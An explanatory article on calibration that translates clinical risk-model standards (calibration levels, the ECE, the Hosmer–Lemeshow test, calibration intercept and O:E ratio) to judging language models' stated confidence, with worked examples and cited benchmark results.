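# Clinical calibration standards and how to judge the confidence of language models

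## What calibration means for a patient's risk and for a model's confidence

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occur. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. Medical statisticians care about calibration because doctors act on predicted risks. It now also matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can attach probabilities to their own answers. Researchers usually judge those probabilities by a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Medical statisticians use several measures because probabilities can be wrong in several ways.

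### One patient and one predicted risk

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses what doctors know about a patient to estimate the probability of a health outcome. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a disease is already present, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance that an outcome will occur later.

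ADNEX is a diagnostic model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use 10% as the threshold between conservative and advanced surgery, so a woman with a predicted risk of 8% would probably have the smaller operation. Whether her tumour proves malignant or benign, her result alone can't show that 8% was the right figure. Checking it requires a group of patients. Of a hundred women with a predicted risk of 8%, about eight should turn out to have cancer.

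*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested the ADNEX model on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The model was good at ranking the women by risk, an ability statisticians call discrimination. Its AUROC was 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one 91% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. But the predicted probabilities were too low. They added up to about 353 cancers, and the actual number, 434, was 23% higher.

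The AUROC does not reflect this, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then come close to the 10% line. Conversely, a model that gave all 894 women a risk of 49% would be right on average but could not distinguish women at higher risk from those at lower risk.

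The distinction matters to patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model that predicts whether in vitro fertilisation will lead to a live birth. Even if the model ranks couples well, probabilities that are much too high give them false hope at an already difficult time.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, sorted calibration into four levels of increasing strictness:

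- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk equals the overall event rate.
- Weak calibration: the predictions are right on average and also, on the whole, neither too extreme nor too timid.
- Moderate calibration: among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% have the event, and likewise at every other level of risk.
- Strong calibration: predicted risk equals the event rate for every combination of the patient characteristics that the model uses.

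The gap between moderate and strong calibration is larger than it looks. If a model gives 200 women a predicted risk of 10% and 20 of them have cancer, it is moderately calibrated at that level of risk. But if 100 of the women are under fifty, with 4 cancers, and the other 100 are older, with 16, then 10% is too high for the younger group and too low for the older one. The model is therefore not strongly calibrated, even though it uses age.

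Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration unrealistic because it requires a model that is fully correct for the population, and they warn that pursuing it encourages needlessly complicated models. They recommend aiming for moderate calibration instead, which they prove is enough to guarantee that decisions based on the model are not harmful. Analysts check mean calibration with the calibration intercept, weak calibration with both the intercept and the calibration slope, and moderate calibration with a smooth curve of how often the event occurs at each predicted risk.

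### Who sets the standards, and who follows them

Much of the current advice on measures comes from STRATOS, an international initiative that writes guidance on statistical methods for observational research. Its group on diagnostic tests and prediction models, which did the ADNEX analysis above, reviewed 32 measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), published in final form in *The Lancet Digital Health* that December. The group does not include the ECE among the four things it recommends as essential to report, which are the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit (which weighs correct interventions against wrong ones), and a plot of the predicted probabilities that separates patients with the event from those without it.

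Two other documents guide researchers who write up studies of prediction models and readers who appraise them. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) list 27 items to report when developing or testing a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. Their accompanying *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) sets discrimination and calibration, including calibration plots, as the general minimum. It also calls for confidence intervals, results for key subgroups, and an account of any recalibration, meaning any adjustment of the model's probabilities after the test. For readers, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. One of the 18 is whether they evaluated performance appropriately, with calibration, discrimination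 and net benefit as examples.

The standards specify which results readers should see, but they don't set a pass mark. Collins and colleagues write that deciding how much miscalibration makes a model poor is subjective, and they object to calling any model "validated" merely because someone has run a validation study.

Even so, medical researchers often leave calibration out. In *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, a 2014 review, Collins, de Groot and colleagues found that 53 of 78 studies that tested a model on new patients did not report evaluating calibration. In *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement* (2026), Whittle, Legha and colleagues found that 57 of 89 cancer studies from two months of 2023 had assessed it. That is 64%, compared with 32% in the earlier review, but the earlier review was not limited to cancer, so the apparent improvement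 is uncertain. The 2023 studies were also published before TRIPOD+AI.

The record looks worse where researchers use machine learning. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* reviews 62 studies, of which 76% reported discrimination and 18% reported calibration. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviews 169 studies of AI models for kidney disease. Only 12 reported calibration, and those tended to be better designed. *Changes in prediction modelling in biomedicine*, by Lusa, Kappenberg and colleagues, pools eight reviews covering 1,448 models. Reporting of discrimination had become more common over the years, while assessment of calibration was less common. The clinical standard is therefore a recommendation that a good part of medicine does not meet.

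### How to get a confidence out of a language model

A clinical model outputs a probability, whereas a language model outputs text. It produces the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities apply to the wording, so a 90% probability for a particular next word does not mean the finished sentence has a 90% chance of being true. Researchers have therefore had to find other ways to estimate the probability that a language model's output is correct.

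The obvious way to get a language model's confidence is to ask for it. The user prompts the model to give a number between 0 and 1, and the model writes the number in its response. This number is the model's stated confidence. Anyone can obtain it from a commercial system because it requires no access to the model's internals.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities. They ask the model whether the answer is correct, allow only "Yes" or "No", and record the probability it assigns to "Yes".

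Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. Here it takes ten answers to produce one number, and a model that makes the same mistake all ten times gets a confidence of 1.

A claim that a language model is well or badly calibrated means little unless we know how researchers obtained its confidence, because the choice of method can matter a great deal. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared stated numbers with "Yes" probabilities on three small open-weight models. They asked each model about its chances on a question before it answered, then measured how often it got that question right. They scored both methods with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, where 0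 is perfect and numbers drawn at random would have scored about 0.3. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the "Yes" probabilities of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct scored 0.04 and its stated numbers 0.27. With gpt-oss-20b, the stated numbers did better, scoring 0.19 against 0.60 for the "Yes" probabilities.

### From patients to questions

With a probability in hand, the clinical vocabulary translates almost word for word.

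| Clinical study | Test of a language model |
|---|---|
| A patient | A question |
| The patient's characteristics | The text of the question, sometimes with the answer |
| The event: "this tumour is malignant" | The event: "this answer is correct" |
| Predicted risk | Confidence |
| Event rate | Accuracy |
| Overestimated risk | Overconfidence |
| A hospital or a country | A set of questions or a group of users |

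For a language model, mean calibration requires that average confidence equal accuracy. Moderate calibration requires that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence be correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Some clinical reporting standards also carry over. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers define the outcome, describe the people who judged it if that required interpretation, and report whether those people were blind to the predictors. Similarly, someone has to decide whether a model's free-text answer is correct, preferably without having seen the model's confidence.

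The translation strains in three places.

One difference is that a language model writes the answer whose correctness it is predicting, whereas ADNEX has no influence on whether a tumour is malignant. Two clinical models tested on the same patients therefore face the same outcomes, and any difference in their calibration must come from their predictions. Two language models tested on the same questions can have different outcomes, because each is judged on its own answers. Suppose both state 90% confidence on every question, but one answers 90% of them correctly and the other 60%. The first is perfectly calibrated on average, and the second is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A new version of a model can likewise become better calibrated by answering more questions correctly, with no change in how it states its confidence. A mild form of this problem occurs in medicine, where a treatment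 given after the prediction can prevent the event. This is why the TRIPOD+AI checklist includes such treatments among the things to report.

Language models usually choose each token partly by chance, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of calibration. Response calibration compares confidence with whether a single sampled answer is correct. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of correct answers it would give over infinitely many runs. The researchers estimated that share from 100 runs per question.

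Suppose a model, asked for the year of a treaty, gives the right year in 70% of runs and a wrong one in the other 30%. Its expected accuracy on the question is 0.7, whichever year happens to appear. Confidence in the particular answer should ideally be close to 1 when the right year appears and close to 0 when the wrong one does. Yang and colleagues prove a simple relation between the two, using the Brier score:

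capability score = average response score − variance of correctness

With a confidence of 0.7 on the treaty question, the squared error is 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, which averages to 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Subtracting the variance, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, gives a capability score of 0, which is perfect. With a confidence of 0.9, the average response score is 0.25, and subtracting 0.21 leaves 0.04, the square of the gap between the confidence of 0.9 and the accuracy of 0.7. The 0.21 comes from chance, and no single confidence for the question as a whole could avoid it.

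The result of one attempt is a weak guide to the next. When Yang and colleagues ran Olmo on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, expected accuracy ranged from 0 to 1 both for the questions it got wrong on a single try and for those it got right. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, but someone who assumed from one failed attempt that the model always fails would predict zero. On a set of mathematics problems, the researchers predicted the success of the model Qwen3-8B over repeated attempts from perfect knowledge of whether one answer was correct. The mean squared error of these predictions rose from 0.05 for one attempt to 0.15 for 64. The error of an estimator trained on expected accuracy fell from 0.05 to 0.01 as the number of attempts grew.

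A language model is strongly calibrated, in the clinical sense, if its confidence matches its expected accuracy on every question, where each question counts as its own combination of characteristics. Medical statisticians cannot check this patient by patient, because each patient has only one outcome. A language model can answer the same question a hundred times, so researchers can at least measure strong calibration, the least attainable of the four levels. Mean, weak and moderate calibration are less demanding and concern groups of questions. One sampled answer per question is enough to check them, because the randomness in individual answers averages out over many questions.

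The last difficulty arises only when the event is "this answer is correct". People also ask language models for forecasts, such as the probability that a river will flood before June. Whether the river floods doesn't depend on what the model writes, and two models asked about it are predicting the same outcome. This is much like a prognostic model predicting what will happen to a patient. One remaining difference is that a language model may give 20% on one run and 35% on the next, whereas a regression formula always returns the same risk for the same inputs. Even so, the clinical methods need much less adjustment for these forecasts than for a model's confidence in its own answers.

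### Log-odds

The calibration intercept and slope use log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p), so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39, and 20% has −1.39.

The log-odds scale stretches out probabilities near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. This is reasonable because going from 98% to 99% halves the chance of being wrong, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it.

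The woman with a predicted risk of 8% has log-odds of −2.44. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX and estimated that its predictions were on average too low by 0.81 on this scale. If that average correction holds for women like her, her log-odds rise to −1.63, a risk of 16%, which is well above the threshold for advanced surgery. The same shift would raise a risk of 50% to 69%, but a risk of 95% only to 98%.

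A logistic regression never returns a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, but a language model can output a confidence of 100%. The log-odds are then undefined, because the odds are 1/(1−1). Before computing an intercept or a slope, the analyst has to replace such values with, for instance, 99% or 99.9%, which differ by 2.3 in log-odds.

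## What the expected calibration error computes and what it discards

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an analyst groups a model's answers by confidence and combines the groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy into one number. The formula is

ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The vertical bars stand for the absolute value, which turns a negative difference into a positive one. An ECE of 0 is the best possible score. An ECE of 0.10, which many papers print as 10%, means an average gap of ten percentage points.

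### The calculation, step by step

Suppose a language model, Model A, answers 1,000 questions. It states 45% confidence on 500 of them and gets 35% of those right, and it states 65% on the other 500 and gets 55% right.

The analyst starts by sorting the answers into groups by confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, each of which includes its upper end but not its lower one. With ten intervals, Model A's 45% answers fall in the 40–50% group and its 65% answers in the 60–70% group. After this step, an answer's confidence affects the result only through its group's average. Answers at 91% and 100% share a group, although 91% confidence implies about one error in eleven answers and 100% implies none.

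The next step is to calculate the mean confidence in each group and the share of its answers that were right. Errors inside a group can cancel in these averages. Suppose half the answers in the top group have a confidence of 92% and are right 98% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 98% and are right 92% of the time. Both averages are 95%, so the group looks perfectly calibrated, even though the model is right more often on the answers it is less confident about.

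Model A's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.10 in each group. That difference does not show where on the confidence scale it arose. For the same ten-point gap, a model that states 55% and is right 45% of the time makes 1.2 times as many errors as it predicts, while one that states 99% and is right 89% of the time makes eleven times as many.

Taking the absolute value then removes the sign of each gap. Model A is overconfident in both groups, but an underconfident model that stated 35% and 55% and was right 45% and 65% of the time would have the same absolute gaps.

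The analyst multiplies each gap by the group's share of the answers, so each of Model A's two groups contributes 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Small groups count for little. If a model states 99% on ten answers out of a thousand and gets five right, the group adds only 0.01 × 0.49, or about 0.005, to the ECE. Someone who relied on the model only when it stated 99% would be wrong half the time. The weights also make the ECE depend on the choice of questions. A model that is perfectly calibrated at 50% and twenty points off at 90% has an ECE of 0.02 if a tenth of its answers are at 90%, and 0.18 if nine tenths are.

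Model A's weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.10. The same ECE could come from a model that is off by 50 percentage points on a fifth of its answers and perfectly calibrated on the rest.

### From yes-or-no predictions to language models

The expected calibration error (ECE) comes from a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. They defined it to compare methods of correcting a model's probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes, and divided the predictions into ten groups. The ECE compared the predicted probability of an event with how often the event occurred, much as a clinical study would. In one of their simulations, a model ranked the cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but still had an ECE of 0.14. They also defined a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between predicted probability and observed frequency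 in any group, whatever the group's size.

Guo and colleagues applied the ECE to neural networks that sort images and documents into many categories. They compared the network's confidence in the category it chose with its accuracy, rather than the predicted probability of one event with the event rate. This form suits a language model's answers. Their main measure was the ECE with 15 groups. A 110-layer image network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer design on the same images, although the deeper network was more accurate. They warned that no such statistic can be comprehensive. When their corrections failed to improve calibration on one set of news articles, they suggested that the choice of groups might partly explain why.

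The measure spread quickly. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) credits it with a surge of work on calibrating neural networks, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as the common way to quantify miscalibration. Language model researchers adopted it with little change. *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, a study of how language models assign codes to clinical documents, uses it as a convenient single summary.

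Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, used the expected calibration error (ECE) to show that their confidence measure beats asking the model for a number. Their method combines token probabilities with a check on whether the model's reasons stay consistent when it must assume first that a claim is true and then that it is false. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of claims, the ECE fell from 23.5% with stated confidence to 12.9% with the new method. That is a clear improvement, but a user can't tell from the 12.9% alone whether the new method's confidence scores tend to be too high or too low.

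### Four models with an ECE of 0.10

Three more invented models show how much can hide behind one value. Each answers 1,000 questions.

| Model | Answers | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 45% | 35% | +10 points |
| A | 500 | 65% | 55% | +10 points |
| B | 500 | 35% | 45% | −10 points |
| B | 500 | 65% | 55% | +10 points |
| C | 500 | 45% | 35% | +10 points |
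| C | 500 | 55% | 65% | −10 points |
| D | 250 | 30% | 40% | −10 points |
| D | 500 | 50% | 40% | +10 points |
| D | 250 | 70% | 80% | −10 points |

Every gap is ten points in one direction or the other, so with ten groups all four models have an ECE of exactly 0.10. Each model also has a maximum calibration error of 0.10 and a mean squared gap of 0.01, so none of the three measures distinguishes between them.

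Yet the models need different corrections. Model A is overconfident throughout, and subtracting ten percentage points from every confidence would fix it. The other three have a mean confidence of 50%, which matches their accuracy. Model B's confidences are too far from 50%. Moving each one to a third of its distance from 50%, so that 65% became 55% and 35% became 45%, would calibrate the model perfectly. The same adjustment would raise Model C's ECE from 0.10 to 0.13, because its confidences are already too close to 50%. Model D is underconfident at both ends and overconfident in the middle, and no single shift or stretch of its confidences can fix that. The calibration intercept distinguishes A from the other three, and the calibration slope distinguishes B from C.

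Real models differ in the same way. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in more than 100 languages, using the probability that a model gave to its chosen option in a multiple-choice question. On one of the paper's two question sets, the average ECE across languages other than English was 23.1% for LLaMA3 and 26.8% for Aya, a model built for many languages. These scores are similar, but when Zhou and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy, they found that LLaMA3 was underconfident in those languages and Aya overconfident. The ECE does not distinguish between these errors. A user who discounted both models' confidence would make LLaMA3's calibration worse.

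### How the groups change the result

Model D's ECE of 0.10 also depends on how the analyst groups the answers. Suppose the analyst uses two groups instead of ten and splits them just above 50%. The lower group now holds 250 answers at 30% confidence and 500 at 50%. Their average confidence is 43.3%, and 300 of the 750 (40%) are right. The gap is only 3.3 points because the opposite errors mostly cancel. The upper group still has a gap of ten points. The ECE is therefore 0.75 × 0.033 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.05, half its previous value, even though the answers and their confidences are the same.

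Other numbers of equal-width groups give other results:

| Number of groups | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With three groups, Models B and C look perfectly calibrated because all their confidences fall in the same group, between 33.3% and 66.7%, where their errors cancel. With five groups, only Model C does. Model A has the same ECE in every row because its errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel.

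The rule behind the table is that splitting a group never lowers the ECE, because a split can expose errors that had cancelled but can't create new cancellation. Going from ten equal-width groups to twenty cuts each group in two, so the ECE can't fall. Going from two groups to three moves the boundaries instead, so the ECE can rise or fall. More groups aren't always better, because groups with few answers show gaps by chance, which pushes the ECE up even for a well-calibrated model.

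How answers are grouped matters especially for language models because they use so few of the available confidence values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100. For every model, the three most frequent values made up at least 78% of the responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, answers at 95 and 100 fall in the same group if there are ten groups, but in different groups if there are twenty.

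Dai and Wang then varied the groups for two of the models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and specialist knowledge.

| Groups | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of equal width | 0.082 | 0.115 |
| 15 of equal width | 0.095 | 0.132 |
| 20 of equal width | 0.102 | 0.145 |
| 10 with equal numbers of answers | 0.051 | 0.078 |

Going from ten to twenty groups raised the ECE by about a quarter for both models, and switching to groups with equal numbers of answers lowered it by about a third. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. In its text, GPT-5.2's relative change between ten and twenty groups is about 13%, but these figures give 24%, and elsewhere the paper lists that model's ECE on MMLU as 0.07. Groups of equal size are also hard to form here, because GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of exactly 95 on 41% of the MMLU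 questions. Those answers fill at least three of the ten groups completely, and since their confidences are identical, dividing them among the groups is arbitrary.

Still, the variation is large enough to reverse a ranking. GPT-5.2 is better calibrated than LLaMA-4-Maverick in every row. But if one paper reported GPT-5.2's ECE with ten groups of equal width (0.082) and another reported LLaMA-4-Maverick's with ten groups of equal size (0.078), a reader comparing the two would rank the models in the wrong order. An ECE is therefore hard to compare with any other unless its groups are described.

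### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Medical statisticians have had a similar argument. For decades they usually checked a clinical model's calibration with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which also starts by sorting cases into groups, traditionally ten, by predicted risk. In each group, the analyst takes the difference between the observed and predicted numbers of events, squares it, and divides it by the variance expected from chance alone. The sum over the groups gives a P value, the probability of a sum at least that large if the model were perfectly calibrated.

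With each confidence level treated as a group, Model A was right 175 times where it predicted 225, and 275 times where it predicted 325. These differences add 20.2 and 22.0 to the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, for a total of 42.2. The totals for B, C and D are 44.0, 40.4 and 43.8. All four P values are far below 0.001, so the test would reject all four models. Like the ECE, it does not show that they fail in different ways, because squaring removes the direction of an error just as the absolute value does. Both methods also depend on groups. In their 2019 paper on calibration, Van Calster and colleagues recommended against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test partly because its groups are artificial, and that objection applies equally to the ECE.

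Their other objections don't carry over so well. They also faulted the test for its low statistical power and because its P value doesn't show how large the miscalibration is. If Model A had answered only 80 questions, with the same percentages right, the statistic would drop to 3.4 and the P value would rise to 0.19, which a careless reader might take as evidence of good calibration. A much better model, overconfident by only one point at each level, would have a statistic of 42.2 after 100,000 answers, the same as Model A after 1,000. The STRATOS guidance by Van Calster and colleagues warns against both mistakes and calls the test outdated.

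The ECE differs from the Hosmer–Lemeshow test because it measures how large the gaps between confidence and accuracy are, whereas the test's P value depends on both their size and the amount of data. Model A has an ECE of 0.10 with either 80 or 1,000 answers, and the better model has an ECE of 0.01. Chance inflates the ECE in small samples, but it still estimates the size of the gaps, and an analyst can put a confidence interval around it.

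### What the ECE is good for

The ECE has practical advantages too. Anyone with a list of confidences and a record of which answers were right can compute it in a spreadsheet. It is in units of probability, so a reader can understand a value of 0.10 without training, unlike a calibration intercept in log-odds. A single number also makes it easier to compare dozens of combinations of models and languages, as Zhou and colleagues did.

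The STRATOS guidance by Van Calster and colleagues advises against 15 of the 32 measures it reviews, for example because an incorrect model can be expected to score better than the correct one. The ECE is not among the 15, and neither is the closely related integrated calibration index. That index is the average absolute distance, over all patients, between the prediction and a smooth calibration curve. It does not require groups, but it depends on how the analyst smooths the curve. According to the guidance, both measures summarize a calibration plot but do not show the nature or direction of the miscalibration.

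For ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, the ECE (0.091) and the integrated calibration index (0.094) were nearly the same. Neither shows whether the model overestimated or underestimated risk, but comparing the total numbers of predicted and actual cancers does. The 894 women had about 81 more cancers than ADNEX predicted, an average gap of nine percentage points per woman, which is almost exactly the ECE. The average gap can only be that close to the average absolute gap if nearly all the errors are in the same direction, so ADNEX underestimated risk almost everywhere, as the plot confirms.

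Some researchers in medical AI now report the ECE together with measures that need no groups. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* tests models that detect cancer in images of tissue. It reports the ECE for 15 groups of equal size and adds the calibration slope and calibration-in-the-large because the ECE depends on the grouping. It also computes calibration separately for each held-out part of the data and then averages the results, so that overestimated risk in one part cannot cancel underestimated risk in another.

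## Whether confidence is right on average

Calibration-in-the-large is another name for mean calibration, the least demanding of the four clinical levels. Checking it for a language model means comparing the model's average confidence with its accuracy, without grouping answers or fitting a curve. Unlike the ECE, this comparison shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low on average. The result can be a difference, a ratio or a shift in log-odds.

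### The mean gap, the ratio and the intercept

The mean gap is average confidence minus accuracy. Model A is the first of the four invented models. Its stated confidence was 45% on half of its 1,000 answers and 65% on the other half, for an average of 55%. It got 45% of the answers right, so its mean gap is +10 percentage points. The plus sign means it is overconfident.

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E ratio) is the number of right answers divided by the number expected from the model's confidences. The expected number is the sum of the confidences, which for Model A is 500 × 0.45 + 500 × 0.65 = 550. Model A got 450 answers right, so its ratio is 450/550 = 0.82. A ratio below 1 means the model is overconfident on average, and a ratio above 1 means it is underconfident.

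The calibration intercept is the constant shift in log-odds that would make the probabilities right on average. To find it, an analyst fits a logistic regression with the log-odds of the stated probability as the only predictor. The analyst sets their coefficient, the slope, to 1, leaving only the constant to estimate. The best-fitting constant makes the shifted probabilities add up to the observed number of events.

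For Model A, that constant is −0.42. Adding it to the log-odds of 45% (−0.20) gives −0.62, or 35%. Adding it to the log-odds of 65% (0.62) gives 0.20, or 55%. The shifted confidences predict 175 + 275 = 450 right answers, which matches the number observed.

Models B, C and D each had an expected total of 500 right answers and got 500 right. Their mean gap is 0, their ratio is 1, and their intercept is 0 because no shift is needed. All three are perfect by these measures, although each is off by ten points at every confidence level it uses.

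ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, had the opposite error and predicted risks that were too low on average. Its developers used data on 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012, and Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. The average predicted risk was about 39.5%, but 48.5% of the women had a malignant tumour. The O:E ratio was 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29) and the intercept was 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01). Both intervals are well above their targets of 1 and 0, so chance is a poor explanation for the low predictions.

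| Measure | Target | Model A | Models B, C and D | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0 | +10 points | 0 | −9 points |
| O:E ratio | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.81 |

The three measures always agree on whether a model's confidence is right on average and, if not, whether it is too high or too low. But they can make the error look quite different in size.

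Van Calster and colleagues find the O:E ratio more intuitive than the intercept, but its value depends on which event the analyst counts. Suppose a language model states 95% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 850 right. The ratio is 850/950 = 0.89 if the analyst counts right answers, which looks mild, but 150/50 = 3 if the analyst counts wrong answers. The mean gap and the intercept change sign when the event is reversed but stay the same size.

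An analyst needs the individual predictions to calculate the intercept, because the average risk and the observed frequency aren't enough. For ADNEX, the log-odds of those two averages differ by only 0.37, but the intercept is 0.81. The intercept is larger because many women, especially those with benign tumours, had predicted risks close to zero. A shift in log-odds barely changes those risks in percentage points, so it takes a larger shift to bring the predicted total up to the 434 cancers observed.

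For language models, the intercept can also depend heavily on the value the analyst substitutes for a confidence of 100%. If a model states 100% on every question and gets 96% right, its mean gap is 4 points, but its intercept is −1.42 with a substitute of 99% and −3.73 with 99.9%. The mean gap is therefore the safer main figure to report for stated confidence, preferably alongside the average confidence and accuracy.

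### Why the ECE is never smaller than the mean gap

The ECE and the mean gap use the same groups of answers but add them up differently. Take the groups in which the model is overconfident, multiply each gap by the group's share of the answers, and call the total *over*. Do the same for the underconfident groups, ignoring the minus signs, and call that total *under*. Then

mean gap = over − under

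ECE = over + under

Neither total can be negative, so the ECE is at least as large as the absolute value of the mean gap. The two are equal when *over* or *under* is zero, meaning that no two groups err in opposite directions. Otherwise, the ECE is larger by twice the smaller total. For Model A, *over* is 0.10 and *under* is 0, so both measures are 0.10. For Model B, each total is 0.05, so the mean gap is 0 and the ECE is 0.10.

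A reader who has both the ECE and the mean gap can calculate *over* and *under*. *Over* is half of their sum, and *under* is half of their difference (ECE minus mean gap). The reader can then see how much of a published ECE a single shift in confidence might remove, and how much comes from errors in opposite directions.

Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, tested Laya Typed-Decisions, a small open-weight model. It reads a record, such as an invoice or a security alert, and assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers. Its confidence is the highest of those probabilities. Across 2,000 decisions from 400 cases, its average confidence was 0.553 and its accuracy was 0.767, so the mean gap was −0.214 and the O:E ratio was 1.39. Laya was underconfident in every group, by 6.5 to 27.5 percentage points.

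The gaps were all negative, so the ECE was the mean gap without its minus sign, 0.214. For the same reason, it stayed at 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 groups of equal width, and with groups of equal size. This agreement is not evidence that the ECE is a robust measure.

Convai Innovations, which publishes Laya, had reported nearly the same ECE (0.213) in the model card, the document that describes the model to its users. The company advised users to treat the confidence as uncalibrated, and its guidance seemed to warn of overconfidence. Because Laya was in fact underconfident, a user who responded by discounting its confidence would have made the calibration worse. Nandakishore traced the underconfidence to a table of settings that pulls the probabilities closer together. If a company lets Laya handle confident decisions and sends the rest to a more expensive system, uniform underconfidence causes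 it to send too many, whereas overconfidence would let more mistakes through.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the answer key for these cases came from another language model. The accuracy of 0.767 therefore measures agreement with that model rather than proven correctness.

The benchmark's maintainers also measured JEV, a commercial system, and found an ECE of 0.144 but a mean gap of only +0.023. These figures imply an *over* of about 0.08 and an *under* of about 0.06. By contrast with the previous example, JEV's confidence was nearly right on average, so shifting all its confidences down would do little to improve its calibration.

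### Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely seen calibration figures for language models come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from across the sciences, mathematics and the humanities. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and a consortium of contributors built it. They rejected questions that leading models could already answer and sent the rest to human reviewers. Each model tested gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and another model, o3-mini, checks the answer against the answer key.

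The organisers report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead of the ECE. To calculate it, they square each group's gap, average the squares with the same weights as the ECE, and take the square root. Model A has a gap of ten points in both groups, so its RMS error is also ten points.

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) reports the average confidence of four OpenAI models as well as the error. The mean gaps below follow from its figures.

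| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Mean gap | Published RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 35 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 59 | 57 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 83 | 80 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 85 | 83 |

The last two columns differ by no more than three points, so for these models the published error adds little information beyond the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

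Yet the published errors are slightly too low. An RMS error obeys a simple rule:

RMS error² = mean gap² + variance of the gaps between groups

A variance can't be negative, so the RMS error can't be smaller than the mean gap, but it is smaller for all four models in the table. Rounding can explain a difference of about one point, which is enough to account for o3 but not the other three.

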